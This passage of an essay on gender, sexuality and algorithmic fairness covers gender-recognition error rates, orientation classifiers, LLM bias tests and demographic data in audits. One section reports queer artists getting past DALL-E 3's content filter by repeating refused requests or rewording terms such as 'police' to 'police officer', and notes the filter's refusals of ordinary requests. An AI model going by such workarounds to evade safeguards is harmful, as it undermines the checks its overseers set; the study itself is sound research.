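Engineers don't fully know which features the software uses to classify gender. Some studies have found that it relies heavily on hairstyle, even in systems meant to analyze only the face. Muthukumar and colleagues found that the eyes, cheeks and lips were the most informative areas, which suggests that makeup may matter too. If so, the software is detecting something people do, which is close to Butler's view of gender, but presenting it as a fact about their bodies.

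Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, read 58 papers on gender recognition from seven leading journals and conferences, looking for three assumptions about gender. Fifty-five of the papers treated gender as having two categories, 42 treated it as unchangeable, and 35, including 23 of the 28 mainly about gender, treated it as visible on the body. In one paper, researchers puzzled by a face labeled female suspected "a man in a wig" and did not consider that the person might be transgender.

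The last two counts are lower mostly because many papers didn't discuss the matter. The first may overstate how many researchers believed gender is binary, since Keyes counted a paper as binary if it used a dataset with two gender labels. But software trained on that dataset will still return only those two labels, whatever its makers believe.

Keyes also found 12 papers that used such software as a research tool, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned transgender people. One team compared the software's classifications with how Twitter users described themselves. It classified 82 percent of those who used words such as "wife" or "mother" as female, and 86 percent of those who used words such as "husband" or "dad" as male.

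### Photographs labeled by the people in them

Keyes had studied papers, not products. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, examined ten commercial services for analyzing photographs. Eight classified gender, all into two categories. They then tested five services on 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. They left out blurred, filtered and partly hidden faces, so the test was fairly easy. Google's service had no gender classifier. The other four made these errors:

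| Share misclassified | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| #man | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| #transwoman | 9.4% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| #transman | 38.3% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result in the last row is predictable without an experiment, because a program that can output only two genders must be wrong about anyone who is neither. The rates for trans men and trans women are more informative, though people who label themselves publicly on Instagram may not be typical. Some may have been early in a transition, and other trans people may use #man or #woman without mentioning that they are trans.

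Engineers have proposed using gender recognition at restroom doors to alert a guard when someone of the "wrong" gender enters. Suppose 10,000 women use a women's restroom and 50 of them are trans. At the average rates in the table, the system would flag about 6 of the trans women and 169 of the others. A trans woman would be more than seven times as likely to be flagged as a cisgender woman, and Keyes fears that a guard might call the police, who have a record of violence against trans people. But nearly all the women flagged would be cisgender, which supports the queer theorists' claim that gender norms also constrain people who aren't queer.

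How much being misgendered hurts depends partly on whether a person or a machine does it. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. Seven thought that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be the same, and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said that you can correct a person, or that a computer's classification would seem more objective. One of those who thought it would be better said she would just think the machine was stupid. None of the 13 could think of any benefit that gender recognition technology would bring its users. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, and most of the interviewees were imagining being misgendered by a machine.

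### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then at Stanford University, reported that software could distinguish gay people from straight people by their faces. They took 35,326 photographs from an American dating site, where users had said whether they were looking for men or women. They used existing face recognition software to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a simple statistical model to predict orientation from those numbers. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time, and it was right 74 percent of the time on the same task for women. People were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

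Picking the gay man from a pair of photographs is much easier than finding gay men in a crowd. A model that gets 81 percent of pairs right might, at one cutoff, flag 73 percent of gay men and 27 percent of straight men. If 70 of 1,000 men are gay, it would flag about 51 gay men and 251 straight men, so about five out of six of the men flagged would be straight.

Shah recounts in *I spy, with my little AI* that the advocacy groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called the work "junk science", and that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell criticized it in more detail. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men had narrower jaws and lesbians larger ones, perhaps because of hormone exposure during development. The three replied that the differences could come from glasses, beards, makeup and camera angle, since a jaw looks larger from below. They argued that the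 software had learned how gay and straight Americans present themselves when looking for a partner.

Wang and Kosinski accepted that the model relied partly on grooming, but maintained that the shape of the face also contributed. They said they wanted to warn people that governments and companies could already predict sexual orientation from photographs with ordinary tools. One critic, the data scientist Jeremy Howard, agreed that they had invented no new technology and thought many organizations had probably done similar work without publishing it. His agreement makes the warning more credible, but it doesn't settle whether publishing the study did more good than harm.

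A later replication by John Leuner supports parts of both accounts. With 20,910 new dating photographs, his model was right about 68 percent of the men and 77 percent of the women. Heavily blurring the faces lowered these figures only to 63 and 72 percent, so much of the information the model used came from colors and brightness. But changing one person's makeup, glasses, facial hair or pose made little difference to the model's answer, which counts against some of the critics' suggestions. Nobody has shown how much of the result depends on facial structure.

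More accurate software for detecting who is gay would be more useful to a government that persecutes gay people, but a researcher concerned only with error rates would still want it. Shah contrasts such detection with coming out, in which people decide for themselves what to disclose and to whom. He also argues that the technology helps to create the idea of queerness it is meant to detect. The study gives this some support, because it sorted everyone into gay or straight and then presented a typical face for each. Shah's larger claim, that technology companies make queer people seem dirty so that AI will seem clean, rests on loosely connected examples. One is a set of monkeypox warnings that the gay dating app Grindr sent its users in 2022, which did not require software to detect who was gay.

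### More categories, or none

Adding "nonbinary" as a category would not make gender recognition software accurate for everyone, because nonbinary people have no typical face for software to learn and some people reject every label. Training data would also be hard to obtain. Quaresmini and Zanotti found no publicly available collection of photographs of nonbinary people. Researchers who made an earlier dataset of transgender faces took them from people's videos without asking. Computer-generated faces would probably repeat stereotypes such as purple hair.

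Some of the harm comes from forcing a choice between female and male, and a company could reduce it without adding a new category. Scheuerman and colleagues gave Clarifai's service a picture of a young woman standing next to a statue. The service put the probability that she was female at 0.500002. The same company's image-labeling feature, which scores each word separately, gave "boy" 0.91 and "girl" 0.904. A developer whose app uses only the final answer, "female", never sees that the probability was barely above half.

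Keyes recommends not building gender recognition at all. Engineers have trained systems on trans people's faces with some technical success, but Keyes argues that such a system still assigns people a gender without asking them. Being trans means that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes priority over what others assign, so Keyes considers trans-inclusive gender recognition a contradiction in terms. Designers should instead ask whether they need to know someone's gender or are using it as a rough guide to something else. An advertiser selling cars, for example, can look for people interested in cars.

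Scheuerman's team reached a similar conclusion. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), they wanted companies to replace gender labels with descriptions such as "long hair". People can check such a description against the photograph, although a shop could still treat long hair as a sign that a customer is female. Removing gender labels also makes audits harder, since auditors who want to compare the treatment of men and women need to know each person's gender. Whether auditors may guess gender when nobody has recorded it is a separate dispute.

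### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti doubt that a complete ban is feasible, because companies already use the technology widely. They start from an observation by some of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees that one can correct a person but usually not a machine. In their design, the software shows users the gender it has predicted and gives them five seconds to replace it with "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The user's answer is final, but the prediction stands if the user does nothing.

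Quaresmini and Zanotti have built only a preliminary prototype and have not reported a trial with users. Because they trained it on photographs labeled male or female, it cannot predict "non-binary", so at first every nonbinary user would have to correct it. If it otherwise performed like the commercial services, about 30 of every 100 trans men would also have to correct it, compared with 2 of every 100 people in the #man and #woman groups. Anyone who did not correct a wrong label within five seconds would keep it. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that it may be unjust to leave this work to people who are already marginalized. They hope the predictions will gradually improve as users agree to share their photographs and corrections.

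They would also restrict what the label can be used for. People might lie if a label brought an advantage, and a wrong label could deprive someone of a service. They therefore rule out gender recognition for discounts like Berlin's and for access to women-only services. One of their cases is Giggle, a women-only app that Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman, sued in 2022. The app's software had accepted her as a woman, but a person later reviewed her photograph, decided she was a man and blocked her. Removing the software would not have helped her, because the human reviewer had the narrower idea of who counts as a woman.

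A company could simply ask people their gender, an objection that Quaresmini and Zanotti raise themselves and largely concede. They accept a slower and less automatic system for the sake of fairness. But the remaining uses strengthen the objection. One of their examples is an online clothes shop that sends customers to the men's or women's section. The shop could ask which clothes the customer wants to see, which is quicker and more useful than identifying the customer's gender. Feedback also can't correct the labels assigned by a billboard or security camera, because passersby never see them.

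### A test built on performativity

Language models learn from a huge number of sentences in which people have already linked bodies to genders. Some earlier attempts to remove bias kept those links. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues altered a model to reduce its association of men with programming and women with homemaking, but they deliberately kept its association of prostate cancer with "he" and ovarian cancer with "she".

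Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, took their title and approach from Butler. They reasoned that if repeated speech makes some genders seem natural and others hardly imaginable, a model trained on that speech should assign some sentences much higher probabilities than others. They derived three requirements: a model should not equate gender with biological sex, should represent every gender term meaningfully, and should not attach harmful stereotypes to any of them.

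They tested 16 models whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, ranging from 60 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model beginnings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous North Americans. There were ten beginnings, five with typically male characteristics and five with typically female ones. One of their scores adapts the method that Hofmann and colleagues used for dialects, comparing the probability of the same ending after two matched beginnings:

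score = log P("a woman" | estrogen) − log P("a woman" | testosterone)

A positive score means that the model finds "a woman" likelier after "estrogen", and zero means that the hormone made no difference.

The models mostly associated "a man" with male characteristics and "a woman" with female ones, and larger models did so more consistently. None of the other five terms was the most probable ending for any beginning in any model. Another score, which compared the conventional ending with the six alternatives, rose from 0.42 in the smallest model to 3.22 in Mixtral 8x7B, one of the largest. That score is harder to interpret because "a man" is a much more common phrase than "genderqueer", so a model could score high even if the hormone had no effect on its predictions. The matched comparison avoids this problem because the same words appear on both sides.

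Hafner and colleagues tested whether the models had a meaningful representation of the rarer terms by comparing the terms' probabilities with those of 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". Mixtral consistently gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than the median noun. One of Google's T5 models did this with all five terms. But a model could represent a word's meaning well and still give it a low probability because the word is rare. Asking the models to define or use the words would have been a more direct test.

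In the last test, the researchers measured the probability the models gave to 40 mental and 70 physical conditions after "The person who is transgender has", and compared it with the probability after "The person who is a man has". The transgender and nonbinary terms consistently raised the probability of mental illness relative to physical illness. Only some of the models showed this pattern for "a woman". Hafner and colleagues worry that a medical chatbot could blame a trans patient's physical symptoms on mental illness, as some doctors do. But they did not ask any model for a diagnosis, or compare the associations with actual rates of illness. The training data of the models they tested ended between 2017 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how current chatbots, which have had much more training on how to answer people, would treat a patient.

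The first requirement is also harder to apply than it looks. Most people with a prostate are men, so a model that predicts ordinary text well will give the highest probability to "a man" as the ending of a sentence about someone with a prostate. Hafner and colleagues object to models that make other combinations nearly unthinkable, but they do not say how strong the association may be before it becomes a fault. Their test measures the norms a model has absorbed, while Butler's theory is also about what repetition does to people. The probabilities it produces can't show whether talking to a chatbot changes anyone's idea of gender.

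### Thirteen artists, GPT-4 and DALL-E 3

In early 2024, Taylor and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States five weeks' access to two generative AI models from OpenAI, GPT-4 for text and DALL-E 3 for images. The artists included poets, painters, a crochet artist and a performance artist. They met in weekly online workshops and made slides about what they had tried. They sent 778 messages to GPT-4 and 2,092 image requests to DALL-E 3, which refused 401 of them.

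The artists found some biases that anyone could count. One artist asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. Requests for "a queer person" mostly produced pictures of thin, young, masculine people in rainbow clothing. When asked for queer poetry, GPT-4 wrote about "hidden love". The artist told it to leave out the shame, but still found shame in the poem and had to ask again for a version without moral judgment.

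The artists also complained about style and respectability. A Native American artist could not get DALL-E 3 to imitate the asymmetrical pottery of Juan Quezada, because it kept filling the empty space with repeated patterns. Another artist asked for a tornado and got butterflies as well. Several preferred older image models, which made stranger pictures. One wondered why a queer perspective should count as "not safe for work", and who had decided what counted. Yet the artists found the models useful for cover letters, computer code and sketches for clients, where they wanted a conventional result.

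The artists also found ways around the filters. Repeating a refused request sometimes worked. One artist asked for two loaves of bread in the style of Tom of Finland, who was known for homoerotic drawings. Another found that DALL-E 3 refused "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", and used that term to make a satirical picture. Taylor and colleagues describe these workarounds as what Ahmed called queer use, and the models' tendency to produce cheerful, symmetrical and sexless work as straightening.

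The researchers also found that words including "erotic", "police" and "female" were associated with refusals, while "safe", "officer" and "male" were associated with acceptance. This is weak evidence about the filter in general, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. One participant made 713 of the 2,092 requests, about a third, and 1,499 requests used a prompt that appeared more than once. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the frustration was specific to queer artists. Straight artists who like ugly or frightening pictures might have complained just as much about the butterflies. This matters less to Taylor and colleagues because they use "straight" in Ahmed's broad sense.

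### Queer theory or attention to queer people

Taylor and colleagues distinguish research that uses queer theory from research about LGBTQ+ people, and say their own does both. Much of the evidence on gender and sexuality in computing required only research about LGBTQ+ people. Scheuerman and colleagues found high error rates for trans men by including trans men in the test. An auditor could count the couples in pictures of intimacy without knowing Ahmed's work. Several of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees said, speaking about their own lives, that gender is internal and can't be read from a face.

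Some arguments against gender recognition software conflict with queer theory. Keyes gives priority to self-knowledge, and Quaresmini and Zanotti write that anyone who perceives herself as a woman is one. But Butler denied that people have an inner gender before they act it out. Someone who accepts Butler's view can still think that people should decide what others call them, but out of respect for their freedom rather than because their self-knowledge is accurate. A designer who wants to stop software from misgendering people needs only the principle that people may say who they are.

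The case for queer theory is that it suggests questions that including more groups would not. A researcher who only added trans people to an ordinary bias test might check whether a model associates them with particular jobs. Hafner and colleagues checked how models connect gender to hormones and organs, because Butler had argued that this connection is a product of language. A study that only counted how often DALL-E 3 depicts gay people would probably have ignored symmetry, cheerfulness and the meaning of "safe for work". The theory also explains why a better score can be the wrong goal, as with software that detects sexual orientation. None of this shows that the theory's account of gender is true, because a false theory can also suggest a good experiment. The results have to be judged on their own evidence.

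### What would count as a good system?

In her 1999 essay, Nussbaum also objected that Butler could not distinguish good subversion from bad. Students who tear down the posters of a gay and lesbian law students' association are also subverting a norm, that of treating classmates decently. Explaining why they are wrong requires some account of fairness or dignity, which Nussbaum thought Butler refused to provide.

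The objection applies directly to queer use. The tricks that let an artist draw two men kissing could also help someone make a fake nude picture of a classmate, and the designers tried to prevent both uses. Taylor and colleagues distinguish the two by supporting laws against intimate images made without the subject's consent, while suggesting that users could choose less moderation for themselves, as some search engines allow. But this distinction depends on consent, a norm that the idea of straightening does not supply.

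Butler answered this kind of criticism in *Undoing Gender* (2004), arguing that critics of norms should be guided by what makes life livable for the people subject to them. By that standard, a restroom door that calls a guard is plainly bad. The standard is less helpful for less clear-cut questions, such as how strongly a model may associate estrogen with women, or which erotic drawings a company should let its software make.

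A second reply is that queer theory doesn't need a complete ethics, because researchers can use it to find a problem and judge the problem by other standards. Suppose a hospital's chatbot decides whom to remind about cervical cancer screening. Butler's work gives the hospital a reason to check whether the chatbot reminds men who have a cervix. The standard comes from medicine, and it is that everyone who needs screening should get a reminder. This reply works well in practice, but accepting it means giving up the idea that opposing norms is enough.

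Taylor and colleagues' own proposals suggest a third reply, that there should be no single standard. They want many generative models with different values and styles, and propose training one on the pictures that people rated least beautiful. This suits artists, who can choose a model they like, but it would not help a trans woman at an airport scanner or a restroom door, where someone else has chosen the system and she has to deal with the result.

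## Should people be sorted into groups in order to detect discrimination?

Nearly all tests of group fairness need a record of which group each person belongs to. A bank that has never asked about sexual orientation can't find out whether it turns away gay applicants more often than straight ones. If it starts asking, it will have a list of its gay customers, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand.

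Missing records can hide serious harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone who received treatment for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. As Andrus and Villeneuve explain in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), these gaps largely concealed how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved.

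### The risks of keeping a list

Andrus and Villeneuve nevertheless doubt that collecting more data is always the answer. They describe three risks to individuals and three to communities.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Individuals: loss of privacy | Officials can use records of birthplace, language and contacts to infer who lacks legal immigration status |
| Individuals: a wrong label | A system with two genders records a nonbinary person as a man or a woman |
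| Individuals: use beyond consent | In 2020 US prisons began choosing whom to send home with a tool meant for planning rehabilitation |
| Communities: more surveillance | Far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status after learning that the app had shared it with analytics firms |
| Communities: fixed categories | Software that guesses race from names and addresses treats all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group |
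| Communities: private control over what counts as fair | Insurers defended charging some groups more by calling it "actuarial fairness" |

Most of these examples involve data that companies and governments held for other purposes, so they are stronger evidence against keeping such data than against a fairness audit. An audit may need only a sample of customers, and the bank doesn't have to see their answers. In one form of encrypted counting, an applicant answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. The applicant's computer splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 7,316 and −7,315 for a 1, and sends them to two separate organizations. Neither number reveals the answer alone, but each organization can add up the numbers it receives, and the two totals combined give the number of people who said yes. By counting approved and refused applicants separately, the organizations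 can calculate the approval rate for people who said yes.

Encryption doesn't help a nonbinary applicant whose only choices are "man" and "woman", and it gives applicants no say in what the bank counts as unfair. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore also recommend data trusts and cooperatives, in which people pool their data and help decide how others may use it. But data about members can expose people who never joined. US immigration authorities, for example, bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

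Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* raises a different objection. Courts use risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial, and most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased. Collecting more data on race could prolong that debate and draw attention away from whether courts should jail people based on a statistical prediction at all. This is a reasonable worry, but evidence of bias can also start the wider debate. For example, ProPublica's comparison of Black and white defendants is probably the main reason most people have heard of COMPAS, a tool that produces these scores.

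### Rejecting categories, studying one group, comparing many

The dilemma predates fairness software. *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (McCall, 2005) distinguished three approaches to intersectionality research by how they treat categories.

Anticategorical researchers reject sorting people into groups because they think that social life is too varied and changeable for fixed categories, and that dividing people leads to exclusion and then to inequality. They often show how a category fails when examined closely. For instance, scholars who asked what distinguishes a man from a woman concluded that there are many genders instead of two.

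Intracategorical researchers closely study one neglected group, such as Black women who have experienced domestic violence. They use the group's name but remain wary of it, and they pay attention to differences among its members.

Intercategorical research provisionally accepts existing categories, however imperfect, to compare many groups. The sociologist McCall used this approach to compare wages in American cities in 1989. In Detroit, an industrial city with strong unions, the gap between men's and women's pay was wider than the urban average, while racial gaps were narrower. Dallas had the opposite pattern. But among college graduates, the gender gap was below average in Detroit and above average in Dallas. McCall concluded that no single measure of inequality could represent the rest. She suggested affirmative action and equal pay for comparable jobs in places like Detroit, and campaigns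 for a higher minimum wage in those like Dallas. She could not have found these patterns without sorting workers by race, gender and education.

McCall associates the rejection of categories with Butler and other poststructuralists, which makes it the approach closest to queer theory. She associates the close study of one group with feminists of color, including Crenshaw. Critical race theorists use both methods that keep categories, the close study of one group and the comparison of several. Delgado's counterstories explore an experience from the inside, while figures on the racial wealth gap compare groups. Intersectional fairness metrics also compare groups.

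These are tendencies, and McCall points out that some research crosses the boundaries. An auditor can also combine the approaches, for example by interviewing members of a neglected group to learn which categories a comparison should include.

### Characteristics that nobody records

Many datasets include race and sex, but most omit sexual orientation and gender identity. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) give several reasons in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*. Survey designers may not have thought to ask. In some places asking is illegal, and in others it is dangerous, because the authorities punish homosexuality and already use dating apps to entrap people. Tomasev and colleagues add that these identities can change over time and between settings, so they may be impossible to measure.

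This last argument is weaker than the others. Political opinions also change, and pollsters measure them by asking again. A person's answer can be accurate on the day they give it, but it would be wrong to keep using it for years without checking.

In health care, missing data can hide a program's failures. One team built a program to predict which patients would contract HIV, so that doctors could offer them preventive drugs. In a test, it identified 46.4 percent of future cases among men and none among women. The researchers could see this failure because they knew the patients' sex. Research datasets often omit gender identity, so an equally complete failure for trans patients could go unnoticed. To check the quality of care, other researchers have written software that searches clinical notes for signs that a patient is gay or trans. Tomasev and colleagues warn that such software could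 out patients who had never told their doctors.

Researchers can detect some discrimination without records of people's sexuality. In one experiment, people grading résumés gave the same résumé a lower score when it included items associated with queerness. Another study found that software for detecting abusive language often rated drag queens' language as offensive as that of white supremacists, partly because it could not recognize joking insults. But these methods only detect reactions to something visible, such as a line on a résumé or a style of speech. They would miss a lending rule that happened to disadvantage gay applicants who had never mentioned their sexuality.

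### Training software without group labels

Developers can also try to protect groups without knowing who belongs to them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) does this with distributionally robust optimization, which trains a program to do well even if the people it serves badly turn out to be more common than in its data. For example, a company choosing between two versions of a speech recognizer for 100 users, ten of whom have a minority accent, could use this approach to favor the version that makes fewer errors for the users it serves worst, without knowing anyone's accent.

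| Share of words misheard | 90 majority speakers | 10 minority speakers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5% | 45% | 9.0% |
| Version 2 | 8% | 27% | 9.9% |

Ordinary training favors version 1 because its average is lower. The robust method ignores everyone whose error rate is below some threshold and squares the excess for everyone else:

penalty = Σ [max(0, error rate − threshold)]²

With a threshold of 20 percent, version 1 has a penalty of 10 × 25² = 6,250, and version 2 has a penalty of 10 × 7² = 490. The method therefore favors version 2 without any information about accents. The developer still has to assume how small the smallest group might be, because that determines how heavily the method weights the worst results.

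Hashimoto and colleagues also worried that poor service would get worse over time. People who get poor service tend to leave, so the next version of the system has less data about people like them and serves them even worse. In one simulation of ordinary training, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of retraining, one of them had almost disappeared from the data.

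The researchers then had online workers retype tweets in African American English or Standard American English using different autocomplete programs, and used the workers' ratings to simulate how users would respond over time. For African American English, the robust method raised typical satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. The researchers had assigned the dialects, so the ratings may not reflect what actual speakers of African American English would think. The method did not use dialect labels, but the researchers needed them to find out whether it had worked.

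Bad data can distort this method's results. If a faulty transcript makes the speech recognizer appear to get 90 percent of someone's words wrong, that person adds 70² = 4,900 to the penalty, almost eight times as much as a minority speaker under version 1. Training may then focus on errors that it cannot fix.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, instead used a second program to look for patterns in the main program's mistakes. It resembles Kearns and colleagues' auditor, but it is given only the correct answers and ordinary information such as postcodes. It gives more weight to the kinds of cases the main program gets wrong, and the main program learns from the reweighted data. In a segregated city, this could help Black residents without using anyone's race. Accuracy improved for the worst-served groups on several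 datasets. Random recording errors should get less weight, since they follow no pattern. But the method can do little for a group whose members have nothing else in common in the data, as might be true of a bank's gay applicants.

Both methods are designed to make a program more accurate for the people it serves worst, which is not always what fairness requires. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the health-care program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it should have been predicting illness instead. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, since the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Neither method shows the public how large a gap is.

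### When software guesses who belongs

An auditor needs to label people by group to measure a gap between groups. Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to get these labels. Asking people is probably the most accurate, but many won't answer. Paying someone to label people from photographs or text costs too much for large datasets. Companies therefore often have software infer the labels, which is cheap but carries the greatest risk of error.

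Even software that seems accurate at guessing people's group membership can badly distort the results for a small group. Suppose that 50 of a bank's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a program that guesses who belongs to it is right 95 percent of the time for members and nonmembers alike. On average, the program labels 47.5 of the 50 members and 47.5 of the 950 nonmembers as members, so half of the people it labels as members are not.

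Now suppose the bank approves 40 percent of members and 60 percent of nonmembers. The approval rate will be 50 percent among the people flagged, because half of them are members, and 59.9 percent among the other 905 people, nearly all of whom are nonmembers. The auditor would measure a gap of about 10 points when the true gap is 20.

The same program would distort the gap much less if the group were larger. If half the applicants were members, the 20-point gap would appear as 18 points. This is why guessing works better for comparing women with men than for studying trans people, quite apart from whether trans people have a typical face or name.

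An auditor who knows the program's error rates can correct the result. In the original example, members make up 50 percent of the people flagged and 0.3 percent of the rest, a difference of 49.7 points. Dividing the measured gap by this difference restores the true one:

9.94 / 0.497 ≈ 20 points

The correction works only if the program's mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions. Suppose the bank's staff judge by appearance and make exactly the same mistakes as the program. They approve 40 percent of everyone who looks like a member and 60 percent of everyone else. The measured gap is now 20 points, while the gap between actual members and nonmembers is 18. An auditor who applied the correction would report a gap of 40 points. The uncorrected guesses are better evidence here because they capture what the staff responded to.

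### Illegitimate but sometimes valid

Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that a guess can be wrong about a person and still be useful for measuring discrimination. They noticed that fairness researchers condemn software that predicts gender but also rely on it to study sexism. To explain how both could be reasonable, they separate two questions: whether a prediction restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which would make it illegitimate, and whether a measurement captures what the researcher means to measure, which would make it valid.

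Dong and Wang call prediction "imputation" when researchers use it only to describe groups or to argue for changes in institutions. They consider imputation illegitimate too, because the first objection still applies. It misgenders people and assumes that others can tell someone's gender. They would still allow it when it helps against discrimination in a way that researchers can't reasonably achieve by other means, as long as researchers keep the harm as small as possible.

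Its validity depends on the kind of sexism. The writer Julia Serano distinguishes traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, from oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. A recruiter who avoids hiring women acts on the gender he perceives, so he may also reject a nonbinary applicant whom he takes for a woman. Self-reported gender would put that applicant in a different group and miss part of the discrimination. Dong and Wang apply to gender the point that Hanna and colleagues made about race, that the right measure depends on the question. They give these examples:

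| | Measuring differences in pay | Measuring bias among online recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gender | Legitimate and valid | Legitimate but invalid |
| Gender guessed from online photographs | Illegitimate and invalid | Illegitimate but valid |

They also want researchers to define narrowly what the software guesses. A woman called Alex may seem like a man on paper and a woman in person, so a study of résumé screening should ask recruiters what gender they perceive from a résumé and train the software on their answers. Researchers should report only totals and keep the software's probabilities instead of turning them into definite labels. In the bank example, adding up accurate probabilities would give the right number of members, 50, whereas counting the people flagged gives 95. That alone would not recover the 20-point gap in approvals.

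Some studies would fail these tests. Researchers have, for example, used face-based gender software to compare men's and women's screen time in films. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and consulting their biographies would probably be more valid.

### Where the distinction breaks down

The verdict on pay seems too strict. If software guessed 95 percent of workers' genders correctly and its mistakes were unrelated to pay, a 20-point gap between equal numbers of men and women would be measured as 18 points. That would be good enough for many purposes if nobody had asked the workers their gender. Employers may also set pay partly according to the gender they perceive. Dong and Wang themselves recommend checking imputed results against self-reported data where possible, which is better than ruling out a whole use in advance.

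"Illegitimate" is also so broad a term that it barely helps separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Dong and Wang object even to software that labels a picture of an imaginary doctor a man. Although an imaginary doctor can't be misgendered, they say the label reinforces norms about how men look. They consider this less serious than labeling a real person, so whether a use is acceptable depends on how its harms compare with its benefits. They offer guidance on weighing the two but no common scale for measuring them.

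Imputation differs from other prediction in how people use the results, not in the software. To study inequality in health care, researchers developed a widely used method that infers race from surnames and addresses. Dong and Wang acknowledge that an advertiser can use the same method to target individuals. Deleting each person's label after calculating the totals would protect people better than a promise to use the labels responsibly.

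Remedying discrimination found in group statistics can require classifying individuals. Suppose auditors guess borrowers' genders and find that a lender overcharged women, and a regulator orders refunds. Someone then has to decide which borrowers are women. The lender could ask borrowers their gender, or refund everyone who paid too much, but it should not simply reuse the guesses.

Imputation is least useful to trans and nonbinary people. A program that labels everyone a man or a woman can't show whether a bank treats trans women worse than other women. Dong and Wang accept that software might measure some oppositional sexism by recognizing people who visibly depart from gender norms, but the same software would also help anyone who wanted to find and harass them. A bank checking how it treats trans applicants would do better to ask applicants to volunteer the information and encrypt their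 answers, or to test its staff with made-up applications.

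## Can research that starts from these theories find evidence against them?

Recording which groups people belong to lets researchers compare those groups, but they still have to choose a statistical model and explain any gaps it reveals. QuantCrit, short for quantitative critical race theory, applies critical race theory to those choices. The education researchers David Gillborn, Paul Warmington and Sean Demack set out its best-known version in 2018, in five principles. They argue that racism is central to society but hard to quantify, that numbers are not neutral, and that racial categories are not natural. They also argue that data need interpretation, which people with experience of racism should help provide, and that statistics have no inherent value but can serve social justice.

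Some of the advice that follows from these principles is ordinary good practice. In *How to “QuantCrit”*, Castillo and Gillborn (2023) tell researchers to choose their denominator carefully, and discuss studies that found no racial bias in police shootings. Suppose a city has 10,000 Black and 10,000 white residents. The police stop 2,000 of the Black residents and shoot two of them, and stop 1,000 of the white residents and shoot one. They shoot one in every 1,000 people they stop from either group, but a Black resident is twice as likely to be shot. The economist Roland Fryer found equal rates of shootings among people the police had stopped, but those rates can't show whether the police had good reason to stop them. Another team retracted its paper after admitting that data on people the police had killed could not support a conclusion about the public.

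These criticisms are sound whatever one thinks of critical race theory. But a researcher who checks the denominator only when a study finds no bias will make the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

Castillo and Gillborn also warn against "controlling away" racism. A model that compares Black and white pupils with the same earlier test scores leaves out any effect racism had on those scores. A model that ignores earlier scores may attribute to a school what happened before the pupils arrived. Researchers can report both results so that readers can see how much they differ.

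### Four rules for choosing a model

Researchers often try several statistical models and use a rule to pick one. *How statistical model development can obscure inequities in STEM student outcomes* (Van Dusen and Nissen, 2021) compared four such rules from a QuantCrit perspective, using data on 15,267 students in introductory physics courses at 31 institutions. The students took a test of basic mechanics at the start and end of the course, and the outcome was their gain in percentage points.

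One rule for choosing the terms in a statistical model keeps a term only if it is statistically significant, and another keeps it only if it explains at least 1 percent more of the variation in gains. A third picks the model with the lowest AICc, a score that falls as a model fits better but rises by about 2 points for each added term. Researchers can also choose the terms in advance. Of 60 earlier education papers that Van Dusen and Nissen examined, 12 used significance, 3 used variation explained, 7 used an information criterion such as AICc, and 38 gave no explicit rule.

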